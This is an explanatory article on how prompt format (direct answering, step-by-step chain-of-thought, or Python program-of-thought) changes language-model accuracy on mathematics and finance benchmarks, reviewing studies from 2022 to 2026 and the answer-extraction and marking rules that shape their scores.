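# How prompt format changes language-model accuracy on mathematics: step-by-step text, Python code and direct answers

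## The three prompt formats and how answers are marked

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on all the text before it. The text it starts from is called the prompt. For a mathematics problem, the prompt usually contains the problem and an instruction, called the prompt format, to reply with only the final answer, a step-by-step solution, or a program that calculates the answer. Changing only the format can change how many problems the same model gets right, and early studies found very large differences.

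Researchers report these results as accuracy, the percentage of problems a model answers correctly. They give gaps in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 50% is 10 points. A gap between two formats raises the questions of what causes it and when a tester can attribute it to the prompt, since changing the prompt often changes other things too.

### One problem in three formats

Suppose a saver deposits 7,350 euros at 4.85% interest a year, compounded monthly, and wants to know the balance after seven years. Monthly compounding means that the bank adds one-twelfth of the yearly rate every month and then pays interest on the larger balance. Seven years hold 84 months, so the balance is

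7,350 × (1 + 0.0485/12)⁸⁴ ≈ 10,314.14 euros.

Finding the formula takes a little knowledge of finance, while calculating the answer means raising a number to the 84th power. Much of the research on prompt formats centers on this difference between setting up a calculation and carrying it out. The sample replies below are made up, and real models vary in their wording.

In direct answering, the model gives the final answer with no written reasoning before it. The instruction after the problem might read "Give only the final answer, without any working", and the whole reply is one line:

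> 10,314.14 euros

A wrong reply would look much the same, with no trace of where the calculation failed.

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting asks for step-by-step text before the answer, or shows examples of such text. A common instruction is "Let's think step by step", and the reply might run:

> The monthly rate is 0.0485 / 12 = 0.00404167. Seven years are 84 months. The growth factor is 1.00404167⁸⁴ ≈ 1.403285. Then 7,350 × 1.403285 ≈ 10,314.14. The answer is 10,314.14 euros.

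Every number in that passage comes from the model, including the 84th power.

Program-of-thought (PoT) prompting moves the arithmetic elsewhere. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, proposed that the model should write its reasoning as a program and leave the calculation to a computer. The instruction might be "Write a Python program that prints the answer", and the reply is code:

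```python
deposit = 7350
monthly_rate = 0.0485 / 12
months = 7 * 12
answer = deposit * (1 + monthly_rate) ** months
print(round(answer, 2))
```

A Python interpreter runs these lines and prints 10314.14. Chen and colleagues wanted several short lines with meaningful variable names. They argued that one long equation is hard for a model to write directly, and that names such as "monthly_rate" tie the code to the wording of the problem.

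The interpreter matters more than the code does, at least for the arithmetic. An interpreter that executes the code calculates the final number without arithmetic slips. Without execution, the model has to state what its program would return, so it must work out the 84th power itself. A prompt can make it unclear which of these is happening. On one set of olympiad problems, *Formula-One Prompting* (Nitarach, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, 2026) used a PoT prompt whose last step told the model to run its code. A model with no interpreter attached can only write down a result. The researchers ran the code themselves afterwards, in an isolated environment with a limit of 30 seconds per program.

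Each format has a zero-shot and a few-shot version. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the real problem, and these show the model whether to answer directly, work in steps or write a program. Chen and colleagues used four to eight examples, which they chose from a larger pool by testing them on a small set of problems. Without examples, the model could drift into writing its reasoning as comments, the lines starting with "#" that an interpreter skips, so they made the "#" character slightly less likely to appear in the zero-shot version.

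### Why leaving out the instruction does not give a direct answer

A reasoning model is trained to produce a long stretch of reasoning before it answers, even if the prompt doesn't say "think step by step". OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. The reasoning is often in a separate part of the output that the user may never see.

Nitarach and colleagues tested five reasoning models on IMO-Bench, a collection of olympiad problems. On this benchmark, their zero-shot prompt contained only the problem and a request to put the final answer in a box. The replies averaged 14,670 tokens, the word pieces in which models read and write, compared with 14,715 when a CoT instruction was added. The zero-shot baseline therefore tests what happens without a special instruction, but it does not measure direct answering.

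Ordinary chat models do the same to a lesser degree. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, noted that models such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out steps by default when given a reasoning problem. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested how hard this habit is to suppress in 29 models with freely downloadable weights. They turned off any built-in reasoning mode and counted a reply as long if it ran past 16 tokens. When the prompt did not mention working, practically every reply on a set of school word problems was long. When the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third still were. Length is only a rough sign of reasoning, since some long replies just restated the question, but a second model used as a judge found a reasoning step in 63% of the long replies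 on those word problems.

Testers who want a true direct answer therefore have to enforce it. In a no-reasoning condition, the model's built-in reasoning is off and it must answer at once. Some models have a setting for this, but the setting alone may not be enough. Ariel and colleagues ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off, and it still gave long replies to 76% of the word problems when asked for the answer alone. They also used a stricter method, in which they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after 16 more tokens, which leaves no room for steps. This method works only with models that can continue a reply the tester has started. By late 2026 the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer accepted requests with reasoning switched off, so testers need another way to get direct answers from them.

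### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with reference answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FinanceMATH*, compared the older mathematics and finance sets by size and level before adding their own, and Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built one of the newer olympiad sets. Seven names recur in the research on prompt formats:

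- GSM8K: about 8,500 school-level word problems, each with a number as its answer.
- MATH: 12,500 problems from high-school competitions; MATH-500 is a sample of 500 of them.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest paper of 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.
- OlympiadBench: olympiad-level problems in mathematics and physics, some of which ask for a proof and some for a short answer.
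- IMO-AnswerBench: 400 olympiad problems with short answers, which experts altered so that a model could not simply recall a published solution.
- FinQA: 8,281 questions that require figures from the text and tables of company financial reports.
- FinanceMath: 1,200 college-level finance problems, 40.2% of them with a table.

Luong and colleagues judged in 2025 that GSM8K, MATH and AIME were close to saturation, with the best models scoring too high to be told apart. A better prompt can raise scores only a little on such benchmarks. Studies also often use only part of a benchmark. Nitarach and colleagues kept the 1,438 OlympiadBench problems that were in English and had no images. On FinanceMath, they used the 200 problems with public answers, because Zhao and colleagues hold back the answers to the other 1,000.

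### From the model's output to a mark

In Sprague and colleagues' notation, a tester wraps the question *q* in an instruction to make a prompt *I(q)*, the model produces an output *y*, and a procedure called *extract* turns the output into an answer, *a = extract(y)*. The mark depends on whether *a* agrees with the reference answer.

Answer extraction is the step that finds the final answer in the model's output. A direct answer contains little else, but a CoT reply may contain dozens of numbers, so testers usually ask for a recognisable ending. The FinanceMath prompt of Zhao and colleagues requires a last sentence that begins "Therefore, the answer is", and many mathematics prompts ask for the answer in a box. A pattern-matching rule or a second language model then extracts the answer. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to extract answers from CoT replies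 to its own set of finance problems.

Answer extraction can fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics. In experiments by Ariel and colleagues, one Qwen model left out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 direct-answer replies on GSM8K, and a strict rule cannot read an answer outside the box. The researchers therefore also used a lenient rule that accepted correct answers in the wrong format. Human raters checked a sample of the replies that only the lenient rule had passed and agreed with it on 98.1%. Zhao and colleagues say their procedure sometimes fails to find the answer, so their reported accuracy is a rough lower bound.

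For PoT with executed code, the interpreter replaces most of this. The tester extracts the program from the reply, runs it and uses the value it returns as the answer. A program that crashes returns no answer, even if its reasoning is sound.

On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues rounded the model's number to a set precision and then required an exact match. Finance problems more often have a tolerance, meaning that a numerical answer counts as correct if it is within a set margin of the reference. Tang and colleagues allowed 0.2% and criticised an earlier finance benchmark, BizBench, for allowing 1%. Chen and colleagues allowed 0.1% on FinQA, relaxing the marking for CoT because models calculated badly with large numbers. Nitarach and colleagues allowed 0.0001%.

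For example, a CoT reply to the savings problem might round the monthly rate to 0.00404 too early and get 10,312.71. Another might ignore the word "monthly", add interest once a year and get 10,239.21.

| Reply (euros) | Within 1% | Within 0.2% | Within 0.1% | Within one part in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,314.14 (correct) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 10,312.71 (rounded too early) | yes | yes | yes | no |
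| 10,239.21 (compounded yearly) | yes | no | no | no |

The 1% margin accepts an answer reached by the wrong method, while the tightest margin rejects one that is 1.43 euros too low only because of early rounding. Executed code rarely rounds too early, because the interpreter carries many more digits than a model writes out, so a tight margin lowers accuracy more for CoT than for PoT. The yearly-compounding mistake can occur in either format.

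The last step, comparing the answer with the reference, can mark correct work as wrong. Nitarach and colleagues examined a FinanceMath problem that asks for the expected yearly return on a share portfolio, which is about 6.25%. The reference answer is 0.063. The zero-shot and CoT replies gave 6.3 and the PoT reply gave 6.252, so all three were marked wrong although their calculations were right. Olympiad problems raise a similar difficulty because a correct algebraic answer can be written in many forms. For IMO-AnswerBench, Luong and colleagues used a language model to compare answers, so that "all real numbers except -4" counts as equal to the same set in interval notation. The model's marks matched human marks on 791 of 800 replies.

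Reference answers can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues reviewed the 200 public FinanceMath problems, correcting 15 answers and rewording 45 ambiguous questions.

A tester who moves from CoT to PoT changes the instruction *I* and normally changes *extract* as well, which then takes the answer from an interpreter's output instead of searching for it in prose. Marking rules alone can change scores, so two formats can differ in accuracy even when the model's understanding of the problems is the same, and the gap may not be due to the prompt.

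## Experiments on models that did not reason by default, 2022 to 2024

Language models in 2022 did not usually write out steps unless the prompt led them to, so researchers could use direct answering as the baseline and measure how much the other formats improved accuracy. They found large gains. The size of those gains does not carry over to current reasoning models, which write out steps whatever the prompt says. The early experiments are still a good guide to how well a model calculates with no working, with written working, and with an interpreter to do the arithmetic. They are most relevant to tests that prevent a current model from reasoning, because it then answers much as a 2022 model did.

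### Solved examples that show their steps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoT prompting, which adds written steps to the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. Until then, an example was normally a question followed by its answer. One example in the paper asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The direct version of the prompt gives "The answer is 11", while the CoT version first shows that 2 cans of 3 balls are 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The researchers wrote eight examples with steps by hand, did not tune them, and used the same eight on four of their five sets of word problems.

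The table gives some of their results on GSM8K. Parameters are the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. OpenAI developed GPT-3 and Codex, a model for writing code, and Google developed PaLM.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answering (%) | CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
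| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 |

Written steps more than tripled the score of the largest PaLM, but they slightly lowered the scores of the smallest models, which wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Wei and colleagues concluded that CoT prompting helps only at around 100 billion parameters, although their own table showed PaLM gaining 20 points at 62 billion. By 2024 the threshold no longer held. Sprague and colleagues found that CoT raised the GSM8K score of a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2 from 20.7% to 87.9%, presumably because the model was better trained.

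The gain also depended on how many steps a problem needed. On a set of one-step problems, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with or without written steps. On MultiArith, whose problems take several steps, written steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Wei and colleagues then tested whether written steps helped only because they contained the right equation, using a prompt that asked for the equation alone. This prompt helped little on GSM8K. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table tennis game and 25% more in the next 20, and the question asks for his total. With the equation-only prompt, the model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. The equation wrongly uses the number of minutes in place of points. It happens to equal 9, the correct total, but the model also miscalculated it. With written steps, the model worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5 and answered 9.

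Step-by-step prompts might also help simply because the model writes more text before it answers. To test this, the researchers had the model write one dot for each character in the equation and then answer. It did about as well as with direct answering, so extra length alone was not enough to improve accuracy. The model also did no better than with direct answering when the steps came after the answer, which suggests that it uses the steps it has already written.

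The researchers also read a sample of replies from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Of 50 correct answers on GSM8K, 48 had sound steps and two were right by chance. Of 50 wrong answers, 46% had only a minor fault, such as an arithmetic error or one missing step, and 54% seriously misunderstood the problem. A Python interpreter could have corrected only some of the minor faults.

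### One sentence in place of the examples

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples and put "Let's think step by step" after the question, using the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight solved examples with steps gave 48.7%, so the single sentence produced most of the gain. Solved examples without steps raised accuracy only to 15.6%, whether the prompt had two or eight.

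Wei and colleagues had reported 46.9% for that model with the same eight examples. Two careful runs of the same test differed by almost two points, so a gap of that size between two formats is weak evidence that one is better.

The method needs two prompts for each problem. The first contains the question and the sentence, and the model writes its steps. The second contains the question, those steps, and the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes. A program then takes the first number in the completion. For direct answering, Kojima and colleagues skipped the first prompt and put a similar ending straight after the question, so the model had to answer without writing steps first. In 2026, Ariel and colleagues similarly wrote the opening of the answer into a model's reply.

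The wording at the end of the prompt mattered a great deal on some tasks. Kojima and colleagues repeated their experiments with the plainer ending "The answer is". On GSM8K this changed accuracy little, with direct answering at 12.5% and CoT at 40.5%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, direct answering rose from 12.7% to 54.3%, while CoT fell from 54.8% to 52.3%. With the same model and questions, the new ending turned CoT's apparent 42-point advantage into a 2-point deficit. The GSM8K result is more reliable because it held with both endings.

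### Programs run by an interpreter

Both of these methods leave the arithmetic to the model. Chen and colleagues thought this was a poor use of the model. Models make mistakes with large numbers, cannot reliably solve equations such as cubics, and have to write out every round of a repeated calculation, with a chance of error each time. A program can do the repetition in a few lines, and SymPy, a Python library for algebra, can solve the equations.

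"Program of Thoughts Prompting" tested PoT on five sets of word problems and three finance benchmarks, mainly with Codex. The table shows few-shot results for GSM8K, FinQA and ConvFinQA. ConvFinQA consists of conversational questions about financial reports.

| Benchmark | Direct answering (%) | CoT (%) | PoT, executed code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7 | 63.1 | 71.6 |
| FinQA | 25.6 | 40.4 | 64.5 |
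| ConvFinQA | 40.0 | 45.6 | 64.6 |

On GSM8K, chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting added 43.4 points over direct answers, and program-of-thoughts (PoT) prompting added another 8.5. On the finance benchmarks, PoT added more than CoT did. CoT gained 14.8 points on FinQA and 5.6 on ConvFinQA, and PoT gained a further 24.1 and 19.0. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the numbers in company reports, which are often in the millions and which the model miscalculated.

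GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, also scored higher with program-of-thoughts (PoT) prompting than with chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. Its accuracy rose from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K and from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA. Without any examples in the prompt, PoT reached 57.0% on GSM8K, against 40.5% for CoT, but the CoT score came from GPT-3 and the PoT score apparently from Codex. The open models tested, which had 7 to 16 billion parameters, did poorly with PoT, scoring between 8.2% and 12.7% on GSM8K.

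Gao, Madaan and colleagues proposed almost the same method at the same time, called program-aided language models (PAL). Their prompts also lead the model to write a Python program with variable names drawn from the question, and an interpreter runs it. The two methods scored almost the same on GSM8K (72.0% for PAL and 71.6% for PoT), while PoT did better on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems (85.2% against 79.4%). Both scored about 10 points lower on GSM8K-Hard, a copy of GSM8K with larger numbers. An interpreter handles large numbers as easily as small ones, so that loss must come from the programs or from the altered problems.

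### What made the programs work

Chen and colleagues tested two weakened versions of PoT. In one, the variables had meaningless names such as a, b and c. In the other, the model wrote the whole calculation as a single equation. An interpreter still computed the final number in both versions.

| Prompt | GSM8K (%) | SVAMP (%) | FinQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 63.1 | 76.4 | 40.4 |
| PoT | 71.6 | 85.2 | 64.5 |
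| PoT with meaningless names | 60.2 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| PoT as a single equation | 45.8 | 81.9 | 58.9 |

On GSM8K, a single equation evaluated by a computer scored 17.3 points below CoT, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' equation-only test. Removing the meaningful variable names from PoT programs also eliminated PoT's whole advantage over CoT. On FinQA, the single equation still beat CoT by 18.5 points. GSM8K problems are mostly hard to set up and easy to calculate, while FinQA problems are closer to the reverse. PoT helps with both setup and calculation, but how much each matters depends on the problems, which is a good reason not to quote one figure for the effect of code.

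In a calculator test, Wei and colleagues used Python to compute each equation in the model's CoT reply and carried the corrected result into the later equations. This raised Codex's accuracy on GSM8K only from 63.1% to 65.4%. The gain of about two points is a lower limit on the damage that bad arithmetic did, because the correction worked by matching text, and Chen and colleagues thought the rigid matching left many errors in place. The rest of PoT's lead may therefore not all come from the program's structure. Chen and colleagues give no calculator result for the finance benchmarks, where it would have been most informative.

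On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, program-of-thoughts prompting was much more accurate than chain-of-thought prompting on equations, repeated calculations, symbolic problems and counting problems, and about as accurate on plain arithmetic, probability and geometry. The arithmetic result is a little surprising if the interpreter's main use is to avoid calculation errors, but perhaps the numbers in those questions were small enough for the model to handle without it.

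Models still made many errors when their code was executed. Chen and colleagues read 198 Program of Thoughts answers that had been marked wrong on numerical questions from TAT-QA, a benchmark of questions on financial tables and text. In 47% the program used the wrong number from the document, in 33% its logic was wrong, and in 15% it made both errors. The remaining 5% were correct.

### Settings that favoured one format

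Some of Chen and colleagues' choices widened the gap between CoT and PoT, and others narrowed it. The 0.1% tolerance on FinQA helped CoT, and PoT's 24-point lead would probably have been wider with stricter marking.

In the zero-shot PoT experiments, the researchers discouraged reasoning in comments by subtracting 2 from the score that the model assigns to "#" when it chooses the next token. This value had worked best in a preliminary study, and they reported that the penalty greatly improved the results. The zero-shot CoT scores, which they took from Kojima and colleagues, had no such adjustment. Part of the 16.5-point gap between zero-shot CoT (40.5%) and zero-shot PoT (57.0%) may therefore come from the penalty rather than the prompt. Another part may come from the apparent switch of model, from GPT-3 to Codex.

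The few-shot examples probably helped PoT too, because Chen and colleagues chose the ones that did best in a trial. When they picked only two examples at random, accuracy on GSM8K and FinQA varied by as much as 7 points. Their Codex scores for direct answering, CoT, and CoT with a calculator match Wei and colleagues' published figures to the decimal on GSM8K, SVAMP and AQuA, so they almost certainly come from there. In that case, tuned program examples were compared with eight untuned text examples. This could explain some of PoT's 8.5-point lead on GSM8K, but I would be surprised if it explained much of the lead on FinQA, which is three times as large.

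The GPT-4 result on FinQA has also proved hard to repeat. Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025), in *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*, reran the PoT code with GPT-4 and got 69.38%, where Chen and colleagues had reported 74%. That is about 53 fewer correct answers out of 1,147. The original project had published the model's replies for other versions of PoT but not for this one, so the two runs could not be compared question by question. A change in GPT-4 itself between the runs is one possible cause. The lower figure is well above the 58.2% for CoT, but Khatuya and colleagues did not rerun the CoT prompt, so the gap between PoT and CoT remains uncertain.

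### Training a model on each format

Prompts rely on what a model has already learned, and most models have been trained on far more prose than Python. *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving* (Jie, Luong and colleagues, 2023) compared the formats after equal training on each. The researchers fine-tuned, or further trained, versions of Galactica, a model first trained on scientific text and code. One version learned from text solutions and others from programs, all for the same problems. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, wrote most of the solutions, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer.

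The largest version, with 30 billion parameters, scored 57.4% on GSM8K after training on text. Training on Python programs with descriptive variable names gave 68.3%. Programs with names like v1 and v2 gave 68.7% with explanatory comments and 65.8% without. Removing the descriptions lowered accuracy by about 3 points here, while meaningless names had lowered Codex's accuracy by 11.4 points in Chen and colleagues' few-shot test. Training on programs seems to make a model depend less on readable names, at least on GSM8K. On SVAMP, programs without descriptions still scored 6.5 points lower than those with descriptive names.

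Jie and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5-turbo without fine-tuning, and PoT compared much less favorably with text. Python with descriptive names scored only 2.7 points higher than text on GSM8K (78.0% against 75.3%) and 15.1 points lower on MathQA, a multiple-choice set (45.5% against 60.6%).

The researchers traced much of the MathQA loss to guessing. A text reply nearly always ends by choosing one of the options, even if its working led nowhere, and some of those guesses are right. A program whose result matches none of the options returns nothing, which counts as wrong. In the researchers' own fine-tuned models, about a third of the program replies gave no valid option, compared with 0.5% to 2.3% of the text replies. Credit for guesses alone can therefore make a multiple-choice benchmark rank the formats differently from one that requires a numerical answer.

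### Taking a vote over many answers

Most of the scores so far come from one reply per problem, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. In self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, the model instead answers the same question *K* times with some randomness in its choice of words, and the method returns the most common extracted answer.

Chen and colleagues found that voting over 40 replies raised Codex's accuracy on GSM8K from 63.1% to 78.0% with step-by-step text (CoT) and from 71.6% to 80.0% with Python code (PoT), which cut PoT's lead from 8.5 points to 2.0. Voting over 100 replies also narrowed the gap between Jie and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter models. The version trained on text rose from 57.4% to 69.8% and the one trained on descriptive Python from 68.3% to 72.3%, which cut the lead from 10.9 points to 2.5.

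The likely reason is that replies make different arithmetic slips, such as dropping a digit or misplacing a decimal point, so the wrong answers differ from each other while the right ones agree. Jie and colleagues' counts fit this. On GSM8K, only 58.0% of the individual text replies were correct, against 67.6% of the Python ones, but at least one of the 100 text replies was correct on 94.3% of the problems, against 91.0% for Python.

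On FinQA, voting barely changed the gap between CoT and PoT. CoT rose from 40.4% to 44.4% and PoT from 64.5% to 68.1%, leaving PoT 23.7 points ahead. If a model gets a large calculation wrong nearly every time, the correct answer is rarely the most common one. A tester who can generate 40 replies per question instead of one can therefore close most of the gap on school problems, but not on company reports.

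### Which tasks gain from written steps

By 2024, researchers were using CoT prompts on all kinds of tasks, and Sprague and colleagues checked where they helped. They searched the 4,642 papers from three conferences held that year and found 110 that compared CoT with direct answering, making 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain from CoT was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, which a program could solve by following rules, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, accuracy averaged 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without it.

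They then ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, but many wrote out steps by default, so the researchers had to explicitly instruct them to answer directly. They checked that the direct replies gave the answer within the first 60 characters. The table shows the zero-shot averages.

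| Type of task | Direct answering (%) | CoT (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic and logical tasks | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Reasoning in everyday language | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

The mathematics gain is more than twice the 12.3 points in the published papers, possibly because some earlier studies did not check that their direct answers contained no working. Any working in the baseline answers would shrink the gap.

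The 27.6-point figure also covers widely varying results. Averaged over the 14 models, CoT raised accuracy from 32.1% to 84.4% on GSM8K and from 21.7% to 49.3% on MATH, the high-school competition set. GPT-4o had the best result on MATH, rising from 35.2% to 73.3%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Sprague and colleagues counted as mathematical, accuracy was about 24% with or without CoT, roughly what guessing among four options would give.

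The wording of the CoT instruction mattered much less than its presence. Four common versions differed little in average accuracy on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Few-shot prompts mostly left the pattern unchanged, though individual scores could still shift. For example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 85.6% on GSM8K with a zero-shot CoT prompt and 96.1% with a few-shot one. Answer extraction also added some noise. It found no answer in 12.7% of Claude 3 Haiku's direct GSM8K replies, so that model's direct score probably understates its accuracy.

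CoT gives a modest gain on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to physics. Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. As much as 95% of the gain came from the questions where it did. On the rest, answering directly was almost as accurate as CoT.

I think this is good evidence that the gain comes from calculation, but the split depends partly on the model's own reply. A question counts as mathematical if the model solved it with an equation, even if another model would have solved it in words. Sorting questions by subject would be cleaner, and the researchers also looked at subjects. CoT helped most in some openly mathematical subjects and in others such as business, where questions often involved calculations about money.

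### Separating the plan from the calculation

Sprague and colleagues also tried to find out which part of solving a problem CoT helps with. They separated planning, which turns the question into a precise list of quantities and relations, from execution, which works through that list to an answer. For GSM8K, the plan was a Python program. In one of their sample problems, Courtney counts 48 people and Kelly thinks this is 20% too high. A plan might define the stated number and the overstatement, then divide 48 by 1.2 to get 40.

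They compared direct answering and CoT with three ways of finishing a plan:

- The model writes the program and then states the answer at once.
- The model writes the program and then works through it step by step in text.
- The model writes the program and a Python interpreter runs it.

The first two use unexecuted code and the last uses executed code. The comparison covered GSM8K, GSM8K-Hard and two sets of logic problems, for which a theorem prover replaced the interpreter.

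For many models and datasets, most of the gain over direct answering came not from writing a plan and then answering immediately, but from also working through the plan in writing, especially on the mathematical problems. Using the interpreter was more accurate than either working through the plan in writing or ordinary CoT in most settings. Sprague and colleagues concluded that CoT is a "poor (but universal)" substitute for a proper solver. It works on any problem that a model can put into words, but a tool works better where one exists.

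The scores on GSM8K-Hard show how much accuracy models can lose to execution errors. With CoT, the average over the 14 models fell from 84.4% on GSM8K to 43.5% on this version with larger numbers. GPT-4o fell from 95.8% to 60.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 96.1% to 50.8%. The questions' stories hardly change between the two sets, so most of the planning should be the same. Codex, a much older model, had scored 61.8% on the harder set with PoT, higher than any of the 14 with zero-shot CoT. Bad arithmetic may not explain the whole drop, though, because programs also lost about 10 points on this set.

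The planning test is an imperfect comparison of prompt formats. On GSM8K, the researchers used the PAL prompts when an interpreter ran the plan, but prompts from a different study when the model had to finish the plan itself. The model may therefore have written better programs in one condition than in the other. A stricter test would give the same programs to the interpreter and to the model. The result may also apply less to current systems. All 14 models worked through their plans in fairly short replies, while a reasoning model can spend thousands of tokens checking its own arithmetic, so the interpreter's lead over written working may well be smaller now.

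## A 2026 comparison of the three formats on competition and finance problems

Unlike the experiments up to 2024, the study by Nitarach and colleagues mostly used models that reason at length, and it gave the same five models both competition and finance problems. On average, Python was the best of the three formats on finance problems and the worst on competition problems, roughly as expected from the earlier experiments. This pattern is much less clear in the individual scores. The prompts differed in more than format, the marking rejected some correct answers, and two scores are so strange that something probably went wrong in collecting or marking the replies.

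### Models, problems and prompts

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (30 billion and 235 billion parameters). All five date from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them. Each model answered each problem once, always taking the most likely next token. Luong and colleagues, who built IMO-Bench, ran most of their models eight times and averaged the results, which gives steadier scores.

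The problems came from four benchmarks. IMO-Bench supplied the 400 short-answer problems of IMO-AnswerBench and 60 proof problems from IMO-ProofBench. OlympiadBench supplied 674 mathematics problems with answers, 503 mathematics proofs, 236 physics problems with answers and 25 physics proofs. FinanceMath supplied 200 problems. The fourth benchmark has only 18 cryptography proofs, too few to show much about prompt formats.

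The wording of each format changed from one benchmark to the next:

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | CoT | PoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-Bench | The problem, with the answer in a box | "Let's think step-by-step", with the answer in a box | Write Python, print the result, return only the code, then put the answer in a box |
| OlympiadBench | Calculate the answer and end with a fixed closing sentence | Follow five numbered steps and end with the same sentence | Write Python, explain it and run it |
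| FinanceMath | Answer as a financial expert, to three decimals | Think step by step and end with a fixed sentence, to three decimals | Write a Python function like the sample shown and end with a fixed sentence, to three decimals |

Several of these prompts have flaws that could affect the scores. The IMO-Bench PoT prompt contradicts itself by telling the model to return only code and also to put its answer in a box. The FinanceMath PoT prompt includes a complete sample program, which calculates how long a company takes to collect its bills, while the zero-shot and CoT prompts include no examples. The FinanceMath zero-shot prompt also looks garbled, because it contains the sentence "Therefore, the answer is {final answer}" but lacks the CoT prompt's instruction to end the reply with it.

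The researchers used the three formats as baselines for a fourth prompt they had designed, called Formula-One or F-1. With F-1, the model writes down the known quantities and the governing equations, then solves the problem with steps, code or a direct calculation, whichever suits. F-1 scored an average of 5.8 points higher than CoT and 8.4 points higher than PoT across the four benchmarks. Its largest lead over CoT, 13.3 points, was on FinanceMath.

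Researchers rarely tune baselines as carefully as their own method, and on FinanceMath the F-1 prompt had an advantage unrelated to equations. Its strict "output contract" required the last line of the reply to read "Final Answer (3 decimal)" followed by a number. None of the other prompts specified the ending as strictly, so some of the 13.3 points may come from replies that were easier to mark.

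Prompt wording can also greatly reduce accuracy. As a control, the researchers tested F-1 on sorting words alphabetically, a task without equations. GPT-5 sorted 98.8% of the lists correctly with a plain prompt and 46.8% with F-1, where it tried to treat the sorting as algebra.

### The published averages

The table shows the average accuracy of the five models.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot (%) | CoT (%) | PoT (%) |
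|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-Bench | 43.0 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 49.0 | 55.9 | 42.2 |
| FinanceMath | 30.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 |

For the first two benchmarks, the researchers gave each part of the benchmark equal weight, regardless of its size. The 25 physics proofs and the 674 mathematics problems with answers each make up a quarter of the OlympiadBench average, so one physics proof counts 27 times as much as one of those mathematics problems. If every problem counts equally, the OlympiadBench averages become 46.3% for zero-shot, 53.6% for CoT and 48.7% for PoT. This moves PoT from 7 points behind zero-shot to 2 points ahead.

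### Zero-shot replies were as long as CoT replies

As on IMO-Bench, the models reasoned on the other benchmarks without being asked to. The table gives the average number of tokens per problem, including the prompt, which averaged about 400 tokens.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | CoT | PoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-Bench | 14,670 | 14,715 | 12,421 |
| OlympiadBench | 11,221 | 11,517 | 9,236 |
| FinanceMath | 1,996 | 2,460 | 2,585 |

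On the two competition benchmarks, the CoT instruction lengthened the exchange by less than 3%. On FinanceMath it added 23%, mostly because of Qwen3-30B, which went from 2,708 to 3,987 tokens. The gap between zero-shot and CoT in this study therefore does not measure how much written reasoning helps.

The models reasoned less with the PoT prompt than with CoT, with exchanges 16% shorter on IMO-Bench and 20% shorter on OlympiadBench. Some of PoT's lower scores on competition problems may come from this reduced reasoning rather than from any weakness of code.

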